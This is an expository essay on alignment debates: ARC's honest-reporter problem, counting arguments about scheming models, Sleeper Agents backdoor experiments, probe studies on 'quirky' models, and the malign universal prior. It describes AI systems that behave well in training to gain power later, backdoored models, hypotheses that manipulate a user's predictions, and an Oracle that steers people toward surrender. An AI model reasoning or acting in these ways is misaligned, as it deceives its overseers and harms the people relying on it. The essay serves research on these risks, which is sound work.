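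Demski also describes plans that survive a failed assumption. Suppose a plan has three separate arguments for its safety, each relying on a different pair of three assumptions. If any one assumption is false, one argument still stands. If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of being true, a plan based on only one of the arguments has an 81% chance that both its assumptions hold. With all three arguments, at least two of the three assumptions must hold, which has a chance of about 97%. A breaker would have to find a story in which two assumptions fail together. He warns that such figures are easy to inflate. A paper might claim that its plan could survive six failures when none of its arguments is convincing.

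### Asking the breaker for a number

The rival view is that a breaker should estimate how likely the failure is, because claims of mere possibility seldom conflict. A builder who says a method may work and a breaker who says it may fail can both be right, and neither has given the other a reason to change course. Yudkowsky faced this objection long before ARC's game existed. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), he wrote that he tries to ask whether a possible future is "allowed to happen" or "prohibited", instead of asking what will happen. He was discussing whether an AI could improve itself extremely fast, and a commenter complained that critics kept saying other outcomes were possible while Yudkowsky kept replying that this one was.

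It is hard to attach a probability to a failure story that meets Christiano's test, because each detail the breaker adds makes it clearer that the failure could happen but makes that exact sequence of events less likely. A story with ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance of coming true as told, and one with twenty has about a 1% chance. A builder could demand detail for an hour and then dismiss the result as too specific. The estimate should therefore be for the general kind of failure, such as a system that learns to satisfy its raters by deceiving them, while the detailed story serves only to show that this kind of failure is possible. Details may also distort judgement in the other direction, because a vivid account can seem more likely than a vague one. Yudkowsky concedes in a 2008 post that imagining specific outcomes can bias people, compared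 with imagining a typical case.

Estimating the general kind is harder because it requires forecasting what large networks will learn and how they will generalise, a question the worst-case game lets researchers postpone. Postponing it may be a mistake where experiments can help. A commenter on Demski's essay complained that breakers push researchers to accept one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter argued that, before abandoning the simple method, researchers should run any experiments that could settle whether a danger is real. Demski replied that running the experiment is a legitimate move for the builder, but he doubted that researchers could learn much about far more capable systems from experiments on present ones. He compared this to trying to learn what lies over the next hill by looking only at this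 side. The commenter accepted that the complaint was about how people tend to play the game, not its rules.

Estimates are also easily biased toward what the estimator needs to be true. *Optimistic assumptions, longterm planning, and cope* describes people planning their way through exercises unrelated to AI. Several said aloud that their plan was impossible unless some assumption held, and often added that they wouldn't normally think the assumption very likely. They then put its probability at about 70%. This is an informal observation of a few people, but a builder whose proposal depends on a failure being rare is in much the same position, as is a breaker who has spent months on a failure story and is asked how likely it is.

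## A bad solution exists, but would training find it?

A failure story usually ends with a bad model that fits the training data, and critics use such models to support three claims. The weakest is that the model exists, meaning some setting of the weights gives both low training loss and bad behaviour. A stronger claim is that nothing known about the training method rules out training producing it. The strongest is that training would probably produce it.

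It is easy to show that a bad solution exists. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced bad networks. They added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on a set of examples outside the training data. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that was perfect on the training data and scored 98.5% on the test data, even though many of the bad networks had weights close to those of the good ones. It would therefore have been wrong to predict from the bad networks' existence that ordinary training would produce one.

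ARC needs to show only that training might find the human simulator, not that this is the more likely result. The human simulator has the same loss as the direct translator, and Christiano and colleagues write that the possibility that training will find it "is enough to make us worried".

Someone who forecasts that a method will lead to disaster needs to show that training would find the bad solution, or at least that it has a substantial chance of doing so. A builder can make the opposite mistake by arguing that because training has produced good models so far, it cannot produce a bad one. Past success makes a bad model less likely but doesn't rule it out, especially if future models will differ from past ones in the way the breaker has in mind.

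### Simplicity and speed

When two models fit the training data equally well, the training method's inductive bias determines which one training produces. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines which models this bias might favour, in asking whether AI systems will behave well in training only to gain power later. Carlsmith notes that a strong enough bias can favour a model that fits the data slightly worse.

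One sign of such a bias is that a network's error on new data can still be high when its training error reaches zero, then fall if training continues. Both the earlier and the later network fit the training examples perfectly, so one explanation is that the extra training gives the inductive bias time to take effect.

Researchers often say that training favours simple solutions, but Carlsmith points out that they mean different things by "simple". Some mean that a short computer program could do what the network does. Others mean that the network needs few of its parameters (its weights) to do it. The second kind has an obvious advantage in training, because a network that uses fewer parameters on one task has more left for others and can reach a lower loss. Training may also favour simple functions even without this advantage. Carlsmith cites evidence that networks with random weights are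 more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones, though he has not looked into it closely.

An example with invented numbers shows how a preference for simplicity could determine which of the two reporters training finds. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a reporter halves the chance that training finds it. The human simulator needs a description of how people reason, which takes 100 bits however the predictor works. The direct translator needs rules for turning the predictor's concepts into human ones. These take 20 bits, plus 20 more for each layer of abstraction between the two sets of concepts, as when people think of solid objects while the predictor works with molecules, atoms or fields. The real numbers would be far larger.

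| Layers between the predictor's concepts and people's | Direct translator | Human simulator | Which reporter the bias favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 bits | 100 bits | Direct translator, by about 10¹⁸ to 1 |
| 3 | 80 bits | 100 bits | Direct translator, by about a million to 1 |
| 4 | 100 bits | 100 bits | Neither |
| 5 | 120 bits | 100 bits | Human simulator, by about a million to 1 |

Even a very strong preference for simplicity can therefore favour the wrong reporter. The last row is ARC's counterexample to methods that penalise complexity. As the predictor grows, the direct translator may become increasingly complicated, while the human simulator does not. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example is not very realistic, and that the layers cannot multiply for ever because the physical world has finite complexity. But they find it plausible that translating the inner workings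 of existing networks is already quite complicated.

A penalty on computing time might work better, since the direct translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions. Suppose the penalty adds one bit for every 1,000 steps of computation and the human simulator takes 60,000 steps, bringing its total to 160 bits. With five layers, a direct translator that takes 10,000 steps has a total of 130 bits, so it is now favored by about a billion to 1.

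The breaker responds by making the predictor larger, so that the direct translator has to consult many more variables. If consulting them takes 50,000 steps, the direct translator's total rises to 170 and training favors the human simulator again. This works only if the human simulator's own task stays fairly easy. A builder could try to choose training questions that need much harder reasoning, so that simulating a person takes much more computation. Asking about an encrypted message that nobody can decode wouldn't help, because neither reporter could answer. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some clever choice of questions would give the direct translator a lasting advantage, and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

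Another proposal is to penalise reporters that wait for the predictor to finish its work. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft will occur, whereas the human simulator usually has to wait to learn what the camera will show. The breaker's counterexample is a careful robber who first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain that the robber will take it. The human simulator can therefore answer first.

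In each of these rounds, the breaker has shown that a bias could favor the wrong reporter. Nobody has counted the bits or steps a real network would need for either reporter, so the rounds don't show which one training would probably produce.

### Counting the models that fit

If nobody can measure the bias, one might estimate probabilities by counting the possible models. Carlsmith examines an argument of this kind about models he calls schemers, which perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power for themselves or other AI systems later. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, it might learn to want the coins, something that almost always accompanies them, or the reward itself. Or it might want something else in the long run, and collect coins because it expects good performance to help it get what it wants.

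The argument then runs as follows:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to perform well.
2. A schemer can perform well with almost any long-term goal, provided that scheming is a good way to achieve it.
3. So, among the models that perform well, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

People were still using counting arguments in 2026. A post from that May, *counting arguments in ai safety*, describes the general pattern. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". Most of the dispute is about whether training provides such a reason.

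Carlsmith does not accept the strict form of the argument because its last step assumes that training is equally likely to pick any of the models that perform well, and he sees no good reason to believe this. Similarly, most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but people who build cars don't arrange the parts at random. In an example with made-up numbers, he supposes that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and that one step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of possible goals. Then 100 steps are enough to cancel the imbalance, and training a very large model may take more than a million.

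He does give weight to a looser version, his "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still perform well, so without a strong account of why training would avoid them, he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight. He describes this version as unprincipled and informal. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its own situation, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. He lists several reasons the risk could be lower. For example, a schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect, which could harm its performance.

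The number of possible goals might also matter because training with more goals to choose from can pick a simpler one. Carlsmith concludes that this advantage is probably very small. Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, any of which could become its goal. A 50-bit label can identify any one of them. If each bit takes one parameter, switching to the simplest possible goal saves about 50 parameters out of a trillion, or one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity.

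The simpler goal's advantage is small if simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other work. Under the rule in the table, where each extra bit halves the probability, the same 50 bits would make the simpler goal 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times more likely. The disagreement over simplicity is therefore largely about how strongly training prefers a simpler model when being simpler barely improves its performance.

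### The same count applied to memorising

Belrose and Pope object that the strict counting argument, applied to ordinary learning, wrongly predicts that training will almost always produce networks that memorise their training data instead of learning a general rule. A network that learns the rule has to get new examples right, while one that memorises can do anything on them, so there are far more ways to memorise than to learn.

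Suppose a network has to learn which whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 are even, and its developers label 512 of them, chosen at random. Of the 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to classify all the numbers as even or odd, 2⁵¹² agree with the labels, and only one of those is right about every unlabelled number. If training picked one of the 2⁵¹² at random, it would get about half of the unlabelled numbers right, no better than guessing. The chance of getting at least 90% of them right would be less than 1 in 10⁸⁰.

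Real networks generalise far better than a count of the possible functions would suggest. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The functions that fit those examples outnumber the correct one by a factor with more than 400 million digits, yet the network generalised to problems it had not seen. The count also implies that larger networks, which can represent more bad functions, should generalise worse than smaller ones. In experiments they generalise better, provided that researchers adjust the training settings to the size of the network.

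Belrose and Pope fault the assumption that every possibility is equally likely when there is no known reason to prefer one. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides the possibilities. For example, dividing the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give any event a 50% chance. The assumption works for dice only because people make them to land on each face equally often.

They also doubt that a model's goals can be counted. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many treatment plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. Avoiding lawsuits could be called the system's inner goal. But if it searched through enough plans, they expect it would choose one that merely confuses the scorer, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to hack its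 own server or blackmail the hospital's managers. They see a goal as a description derived from behaviour.

Carlsmith replied in the comments on their essay that people do act on explicit goals, for example by buying a ticket because they want to go to New York. He thinks counting models' possible goals makes sense if models become as goal-directed as people who plan. He agrees that scheming is a much stranger hypothesis if models are goal-directed only in a looser sense.

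### What one ought to count

Evan Hubinger, who had published an earlier version of the counting argument, replied in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that they should have counted the programs that produce the answers, not the possible lists of answers. If you choose an infinitely long program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance that it begins with any particular 30 bits is 1 in 2³⁰, whatever bits follow.

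Suppose a program for recognising even numbers takes 30 bits. A program that memorises the 512 labels takes at least 512 bits. The memorising program can give any output for the unlabelled numbers, but this gives it no advantage, because the bits after the first 30 of the shorter program can also take any value. The shorter program is therefore at least 2⁴⁸² times more likely than the one that memorises. Hubinger's count predicts that networks will generalise, as they do.

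A program could also follow the rule on the labelled numbers and do something else on the rest. It would need about 1,000 bits to store which numbers are labelled if they were chosen at random, but only a short extra instruction if they were the numbers below 512. In this count, a program that behaves well in training and badly afterwards is improbable only to the extent that the difference between training and use is complicated to describe.

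Hubinger then applied the same method to deception. Suppose the simplest goal that makes a model behave well takes 30 bits to specify. Deception requires only some long-term goal. Suppose it takes 20 bits to say that a goal is long-term and another 15 to say which one. Each particular deceptive goal then takes 35 bits, so it is 32 times less likely than the good goal. But there are 2¹⁵ such goals, and all of them lead to deception, so together they are 1,024 times more likely than the good goal. The result depends entirely on the assumption that it takes fewer bits to say that a goal is long-term than to specify the good goal, and Hubinger accepted that a critic could dispute this.

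Belrose answered that nobody had shown that training a network resembles choosing a program by tossing coins. The coin-tossing model gives much more weight to short programs, which is a substantive assumption about learning. She could agree that the model leads to scheming, but she took this as a reason to reject it as a description of real networks. Hubinger conceded that networks' biases are not purely a preference for simplicity, though he thought the model was a reasonable first approximation. He found it hazardous to reason about such biases, especially without mathematics. Belrose thought that using no mathematics was much better than relying on mathematics that is obviously wrong for networks.

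Carlsmith's own defence, in the same discussion, does not depend on any theory of programs. If all we know is that Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems reasonable to think he quite likely ate Chinese food. Suppose the city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and Bob played golf last week. A similar guess that he went to the cinema would have been wrong, but that is not much reason to abandon the guess about the restaurant.

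If Bob had often gone out of his way to find Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants would matter much less. Similarly, the success of ordinary learning would be good evidence against scheming if researchers could name a property that training favours and show that general rules have it but schemers lack it. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but a schemer could be simple too. Carlsmith adds that a schemer does not memorise. It pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, and only its circumstances change.

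The human simulator raises the same difficulty, since it too has learned a general rule. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalise "the way humans want", because otherwise deep learning would have no economic value. But its economic success comes from tasks where people can tell whether they got what they wanted, and the two reporters differ only on tasks where people can't tell.

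Belrose and Pope do offer more direct evidence about training. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it sees subtle signs that it could escape. Networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallower networks, which would make it hard for them to carry out long chains of reasoning. Carlsmith thought such arguments were more worth pursuing than debating the general merits of counting arguments. Arguments of this kind mainly concern schemers and don't obviously favour either of the two reporters.

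Belrose and Pope estimate a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less that scheming will emerge by itself in future AI systems. Carlsmith's estimate is 25%, but it covers only goal-directed models that understand their situation and are trained in a particular way. Someone could accept his figure and still think scheming is unlikely overall, if few models meet those conditions.

### Whether training can get there

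All these counts cover only finished models, not how training reaches them. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so a bad model with a very low final loss may be out of reach if the steps towards it raise the loss. Carlsmith describes two ways training could still produce a schemer. A model might develop a long-term goal early on because that goal happens to lead to good performance, then begin to scheme once it understands how training works. Or, once a model understands how training works, turning it into a schemer might be the easiest way for gradient descent to improve its performance.

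The second route is more demanding because it requires a series of small changes that each raise the reward. Until a model knows that it is in training, training also works against the first route by penalising long-term goals that lead the model to sacrifice reward. Developers might exploit this by training hard against such goals early, especially if they could detect when the model starts to understand its situation. A builder who can show that every route to a bad model passes through a stage that training penalises has a good reply to a breaker, even if the bad model exists and is simple.

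### What experiments on trained models show

Hubinger preferred experiments to arguments about bias. In the discussion with Belrose and Pope, he cited his 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments, in which he and his colleagues trained language models to misbehave in certain conditions and then checked whether further training removed this behaviour. He reported that training tended to remove deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones, and at first said this disproved the idea that ordinary training gets rid of it by itself.

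A critic objected that the researchers had deliberately introduced the bad behaviour. The experiment showed that it can persist, but not that it would arise without anyone intending it. Hubinger agreed that "disprove" was probably too strong and that the results were evidence but not definitive. The results weaken a builder's reply that training would correct a bad model if one appeared, but they don't show how often one would appear.

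Experiments with "quirky" language models come closer to the choice between the two reporters. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes 96 models, made by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. Each model learned to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error if the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for instance, the error was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high.

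The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on Alice's prompts only, and in the hardest test on only the easiest quarter of her questions. On these examples, a probe can succeed by detecting either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same. They differ on Bob's prompts, so the researchers tested the probes on the hardest quarter of his questions.

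A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the hard questions, a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the difference between them, which corresponds to a score of about 0.79. When it did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%.

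In this setting, training on easy and trustworthy examples mostly produced probes that tracked the truth. The share recovered ranged from 40% to 92% across the question sets, excluding two where the floor and ceiling were too close together for a useful figure. The choice of examples also mattered a lot. One method uses no labels and looks for a feature of the activations that gives consistent answers to a statement and its negation. It recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy examples, but only 15% when trained on all the examples, including Bob's.

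This is evidence against the claim that training would probably produce a dishonest reporter, at least for models of this kind. It does not refute ARC's counterexample, and it leaves out much of what makes the SmartVault hard. The probes were linear, meaning they only add up weighted activations from one layer. A probe that simple has little capacity to simulate a person, so training could hardly have produced the most worrying kind of dishonest reporter. The researchers had also taught the models the correct answers in Alice's prompts, and they could check the probes only on questions whose answers people already knew. A predictor with no concept matching "diamond" would be a harder test.

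The researchers also built a detector that learned what a model's activations look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of 0.95, although nobody had shown it an example of an untruthful answer. Such a detector doesn't have to identify the true answer, so a builder could use it only to decide when to distrust a model. It would have to ignore questions that are unusual only because they are hard, and the comparison with Alice's hard questions tested this.

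Later work has tested models trained to hide information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it. The researchers recovered the word both with methods that use only the model's outputs and with methods that examine its activations. They call this a proof of concept and recommend tests on more complex models. A single word is easy to recognise once found, and the researchers knew which word to look for.

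*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes getting at such knowledge by training a second personality inside the model itself, which can use the model's own internal states when it answers. Other recent methods instead train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activations. The proposal is based partly on earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models do. Direct access to the model's internal states would make an honest answer easier to give. But if the second personality learns from answers that people can check, a breaker could still ask whether it had become a human simulator.

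## Failure stories about simulated worlds and manipulated priors

Some of the strangest failure stories in alignment concern a learner that nobody could build, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 as an ideal way of predicting a sequence of data. Its hypotheses are computer programs, and it gives more weight to shorter ones, as in Hubinger's example of choosing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that some of the short programs would contain agents who choose the program's predictions to manipulate whoever relies on them. If he is right, a breaker has a failure story for almost any method that learns by preferring simple explanations.

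### Every program that fits the data

A prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives its hypotheses before it sees any evidence. The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, covers every possible program. The weight of a hypothesis, as *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* puts it, is two to the power of minus the length of its shortest encoding, so each extra bit halves it. The probability of a string of data *x* is

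P(*x*) = the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all programs whose output begins with *x*

where *L* is the length of each program in bits. To predict what follows 0101, the learner takes the programs that print 0101, adds up the weights of those that print 0 next, does the same for those that print 1, and compares the totals.

Suppose the data are 10,000 digits of 01 repeated, and the program "repeat 01 forever" takes 20 bits. Another program repeats 01 for 10,000 digits and then prints only zeros. It has to specify when to switch and what to do afterwards, so suppose it takes 40 bits. Both programs fit the data perfectly, but the longer one has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. The learner therefore treats a sudden change as very unlikely but possible.

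The method limits how many mistakes the learner can make. If a program of *K* bits generates the data, its weight is at least 2⁻ᴷ from the start. Whenever the learner gives the correct next digit a probability of only one half, the true program's share of the total weight doubles. A share cannot exceed 1, so this can happen at most *K* times, however long the data run on. The method does not similarly limit when these mistakes happen.

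Nobody can run the full method, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever finish. A program's length depends on the programming language, so each suitable language gives its own universal prior.

### Agents inside short programs

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out Christiano's argument at length. It has five steps:

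1. Some very short programs simulate a universe in which intelligent agents evolve.
2. Some of these agents work out the laws of their universe, discover that a short program could produce it, and realise that anybody using a universal prior would count that program among the hypotheses.
3. Some of them want to influence such users, and are able to work out what data the users will have.
4. They arrange for the part of their universe that the program prints out to match those data, so the program predicts well and keeps its weight.
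5. When the user faces an important decision, they send out the prediction that will make the user act as they wish.

The first step relies on the fact that a short program can take an enormous time to run. Simulating a whole universe from its beginning may need less code than describing one planet, because the simulation produces the planet's details from simple laws. Xu uses the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Christiano and colleagues borrowed for their reporters, to estimate a lower bound on the length of a program that simulates a universe with agents in it. Programmers who compete to write short code have fitted the game's rules into 6 bytes in one language. Xu allows 8 more bytes for a starting pattern that could lead to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that prints the state of one cell at regular intervals, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu puts the reasonable range at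 10 to 1,000 bytes. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess, since nobody has shown that anything intelligent would evolve from a patch of 64 cells.

Someone using a universal prior to make an important decision would already have a lot of data. Xu estimates a million bytes or more, while admitting that the estimate is somewhat circular. Any program that still fits the data has to account for all of it, so describing a universe of agents would take up only a small part of the program's length.

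The switch to zeros was unlikely because its program had to specify when to switch. The program that simulates the agents needs no such instruction, because the agents decide when to stop predicting honestly, and their decision follows from the laws of their universe. This story therefore avoids the usual objection to stories of betrayal, that a model which behaves well and then badly must be more complicated than one which always behaves well.

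Agents who want to influence users can also be selective, for example by targeting only people whose programming language gives the agents' own universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion would qualify, and that about one decision in a thousand matters enough to be worth influencing. Ignoring everything else raises the weight of the agents' predictions in the cases they target by 30 to 40 bits.

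The agents never send anything to the user, and affect the user only because the user's calculations take account of what they would do. Researchers call this acausal influence, meaning influence without a chain of cause and effect. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, compares it with an argument for God. In that argument, it is surprising that you are a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the world and takes an interest in you, and you should find out what he wants.

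Christiano accepts that the agents need a reason to manipulate the prior. Nobody would actually be running their universe, so at most a user would be reasoning about it. The agents would have to expect that reasoning to be good enough for their actions to affect its result. He says that if few agents expect this, the manipulating programs have less weight, and if none do, the argument fails.

### The price in bits

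Whether manipulators would dominate the predictions depends on which programs they compete with. Suppose the data come from a camera on Earth. An ordinary hypothesis specifies the laws of physics and the camera's location in space and time. The observable universe contains about 4 × 10⁸⁶ cubic centimetres, so specifying one takes about 288 bits, and specifying one second of the universe's history takes another 59.

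Michael Cohen, who answered Christiano's post paragraph by paragraph, gave the manipulators a tentative total of 96 bits. He allowed 18 bits for a universe in which agents emerge, 18 for its output not starting before they are ready, 40 for the agents correctly guessing how the output works, 15 for their deciding to imitate the data behind important decisions, and 5 for their deciding to cheat. He also proposed a rival program with no agents, which searches possible worlds directly for data on which important decisions depend, and gave it 30 bits. Both programs must then single out this camera from all the other important sources of data. The table uses an invented figure of a trillion such sources, which adds 40 bits to each program.

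| Hypothesis | What it has to specify | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary physics | One cubic centimetre and one second (laws of physics not counted) | 347 |
| Manipulating agents | Cohen's five items, then this camera | 136 |
| Direct search, no agents | A rule for finding important data, then this camera | 70 |

On these figures, the manipulators outweigh the ordinary hypothesis by 2²¹¹ to 1, which is Christiano's worry. But the direct search outweighs the manipulators by 2⁶⁶ to 1, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, and it never manipulates its predictions. The manipulators outweigh ordinary physics because their hypothesis uses a short description of "the data that matter", and a program without agents could use the same description.

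All of these numbers are uncertain, and Cohen gave wide ranges along with his estimates. If all five items came out at the low end, they would total 47 bits, while the direct search might take as many as 100. After further discussion, he cut the item for guessing the output from 40 bits to 25. Christiano doubted that the direct search was simpler at all. He argued that for any rule that finds important decisions, there is a simpler one that looks for messages that agents deliberately left to be found. Cohen's first impression was that two such rules would differ by only 8 to 15 bits. Christiano also took the last two items to mean that only about one civilisation in a million would attempt the manipulation, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible.

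### Whether the agents could control the output

Cohen mainly objected to the fourth step. In his version, the program writes its predictions on a separate tape that has no effect on the simulated universe. The inhabitants can study their world forever without learning which events the program records. They also can't learn whether a given event produces a 0 or a 1, since for every program that writes 1 there is an equally short one that writes 0. Agents who believed that somebody was simulating them, and wanted the simulation to continue, would do best to carry on as usual.

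Christiano replied that the agents only need to guess. A program that reads a camera on Earth also needs some arbitrary rule for turning events into digits, so uncertainty about which events count as 0 and which as 1 halves the weight of both kinds of program. The agents could try many channels at once, for instance by arranging matter in patterns the size of stars or by encoding the message in the most energetic particles ever produced. A wrong guess would do them little harm, because a program that swapped their 0s and 1s would disagree with the camera's data from the first digit, and the user would have discarded it long before the important decision.

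Wyeth adds further conditions. The agents' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late moment in its history may take many bits. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about universes they can never visit and have computing power to spare. If several such civilisations exist, they may need to coordinate without being able to work out what the others will do. Their hypothesis also loses weight each time an important moment passes and nothing odd happens.

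The guarantee about total error also limits the manipulators, because a program that makes a confident false prediction loses its weight at once. A commenter on Wyeth's post used this to defend a version of the method that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. Another commenter replied that a manipulator can wait as long as it likes to make the one false prediction that serves its purpose. The guarantee also assumes that the data do not depend on the predictions. If the user hands over control of something important because of a single forecast, later data may come too late to correct the mistake.

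### A predictor that thinks it is in a simulation

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the universal prior has distracted people from the real problem. In his story, humanity is in a dispute with aliens and consults an Oracle, an AI system that honestly tries to predict what people will observe. People ask it which choice their president will approve of more in ten years, going to war or giving in to the aliens' demands. By any normal calculation, the humans would win easily and the demands are unjust, so the president would be happier with war.

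But the Oracle considers how it might have come to be in this position. A short simulation containing only an Oracle at a turning point in history would take little computing power, so there might be millions of them for every real case. Somebody might run them to make real Oracles conclude that they are probably in one. The Oracle then estimates which kinds of civilisation are common enough to do this and what they would want, and decides that on balance they would side with the aliens. In a simulation, the simulators control what the Oracle sees next, so they could show it a disappointed president after a war and a contented one after a surrender. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of surrendering, and the humans follow its advice.

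The Oracle thinks simulators probably control its observations, and it has honestly forecast what it will observe without deciding to obey anyone. According to Matolcsi, short programs matter only if the universe is infinite. There would then be infinitely many real and simulated Oracles, so we can't say which kind is more numerous, and a preference for simplicity is one way of weighting them.

He argues that the Oracle's answer is bad for the people who asked, because they and the Oracle should not agree about whether they are simulated. A farmer whose home passes to the aliens has good reason to think he is real, since nobody simulating Oracles with little compute would simulate a farmer in detail. The Oracle, however, may think the farmer exists only as a sentence it has heard.

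Matolcsi thinks the more important reason is that people asked for a probability when they needed to weigh how much was at stake. Suppose there are a million simulations for every real case, but a decision affects a billion times as much in the real world as in a simulation. Somebody who cares about the total effect should then give the real case a thousand times the weight of all the simulations together, and ignore the simulators. Matolcsi says he may well be in a simulation himself but bets as if he were not.

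His diagnosis suggests asking a different question, but an AI that only predicts observations cannot answer it. Answering it requires deciding what counts as important and how important each possible world is, and alignment researchers do not yet know how to give a machine those values.

Some people doubt that a sensible reasoner would go as far as the Oracle does. One commenter on Xu's post was confident that no argument about the distribution of universes could persuade a person to stab their family, because the person would still strongly doubt whether this was the right thing to be thinking about at all. A reviewer of the post replied that this confidence comes from not knowing the subject. If a theory of simulators explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain, people might take its other predictions seriously, just as they let surgeons cut them open.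 This reply depends on evidence of that kind, which nobody has.

### Learners with limited time

Real systems are not universal priors, so a builder can ask whether anything they do resembles one. *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, argues that any user of the prior has to approximate it with a finite computer, and that the agents inside its hypotheses have still less computing power than the user. Yet those agents need to understand the user's predictor well enough to steer it, so understanding it that well must take less computing power than running it. One reply to the post was that such gaps are common, because nearly every problem can be solved by several methods that differ greatly in efficiency. People also predict experts' decisions without repeating their calculations. But a rough understanding may not be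 enough if the outcome depends on the exact errors in the user's approximation.

Xu also discusses a "speed prior", which penalises slow programs by the logarithm of their running time, or one bit for each doubling. A universe that needs 10³⁰ steps before its agents can start predicting would get a penalty of about 100 bits. An exact simulation of our universe would be very slow too, so the remaining hypotheses would be shortcuts and approximations. Xu thinks the penalty might reduce the agents' weight, but that a universe with very fast agents could still have the most weight. He also reports Hubinger's argument that a fast program may itself search for and run less time-efficient programs, and that manipulators could use the time this wastes.

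The reviewer of Xu's post thought the danger was much more general than the universal prior, requiring only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that directly describe the AI's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out which civilisations would simulate the AI. The reviewer considered the first necessary for any powerful agent and thought it unsafe to rule out the third, since an AI may grow more capable. A robust defence would therefore probably have to remove the second, by building a learner that regards itself as one physical object among others. Wyeth, previously a sceptic, changed his mind partly because Solomonoff's learner does not expect to be running on a computer inside the world it is predicting. It therefore treats the location of its own sensors as a surprising fact that needs explaining, and a story about simulators can explain it. Wyeth still guesses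 that the prior is not malign "in practice".

The evidence is even weaker for neural networks. According to Xu, Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to the preferences built into them. But as Belrose objected to Hubinger, nobody has shown that training resembles choosing short programs, and a network small enough to train is too small to simulate a universe. It could still contain a model that predicts well to serve its own goals, which is the ordinary problem of scheming. The Oracle's reasoning does apply to neural networks, because it requires only a capable system that forecasts observations and takes arguments about simulation seriously.

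### A theorem that admits the manipulators

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda (2021), is a rare case in which a builder used a proof to address manipulative hypotheses. An imitator learns to act like a demonstrator, such as a person, in a setting that never resets, so one mistake may change everything that follows. The imitator considers many models of the demonstrator and updates their weights as it observes the demonstrator's actions. Any of these models may be a manipulator that predicts perfectly until there is an opportunity to manipulate.

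The imitator protects itself by asking for help when the leading models disagree. It considers roughly those models that hold more than a small fraction *α* of the weight, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act instead. If one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives 60% and 40%, the imitator picks A 60% of the time, picks B 30% of the time, and asks for help the other 10%. If a manipulative model that has behaved honestly until now gives B a probability of 100%, and an honest model gives A 100%, the lowest probability for each action is zero. The imitator then always asks for help, and the demonstrator's action exposes the manipulative model.

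Cohen and his co-authors prove that if an event would be unlikely were the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability stays below a definite bound when the imitator is in charge. They also prove that the imitator's requests for help quickly become rarer. The proof assumes that the imitator considers a correct model of the demonstrator, among others.

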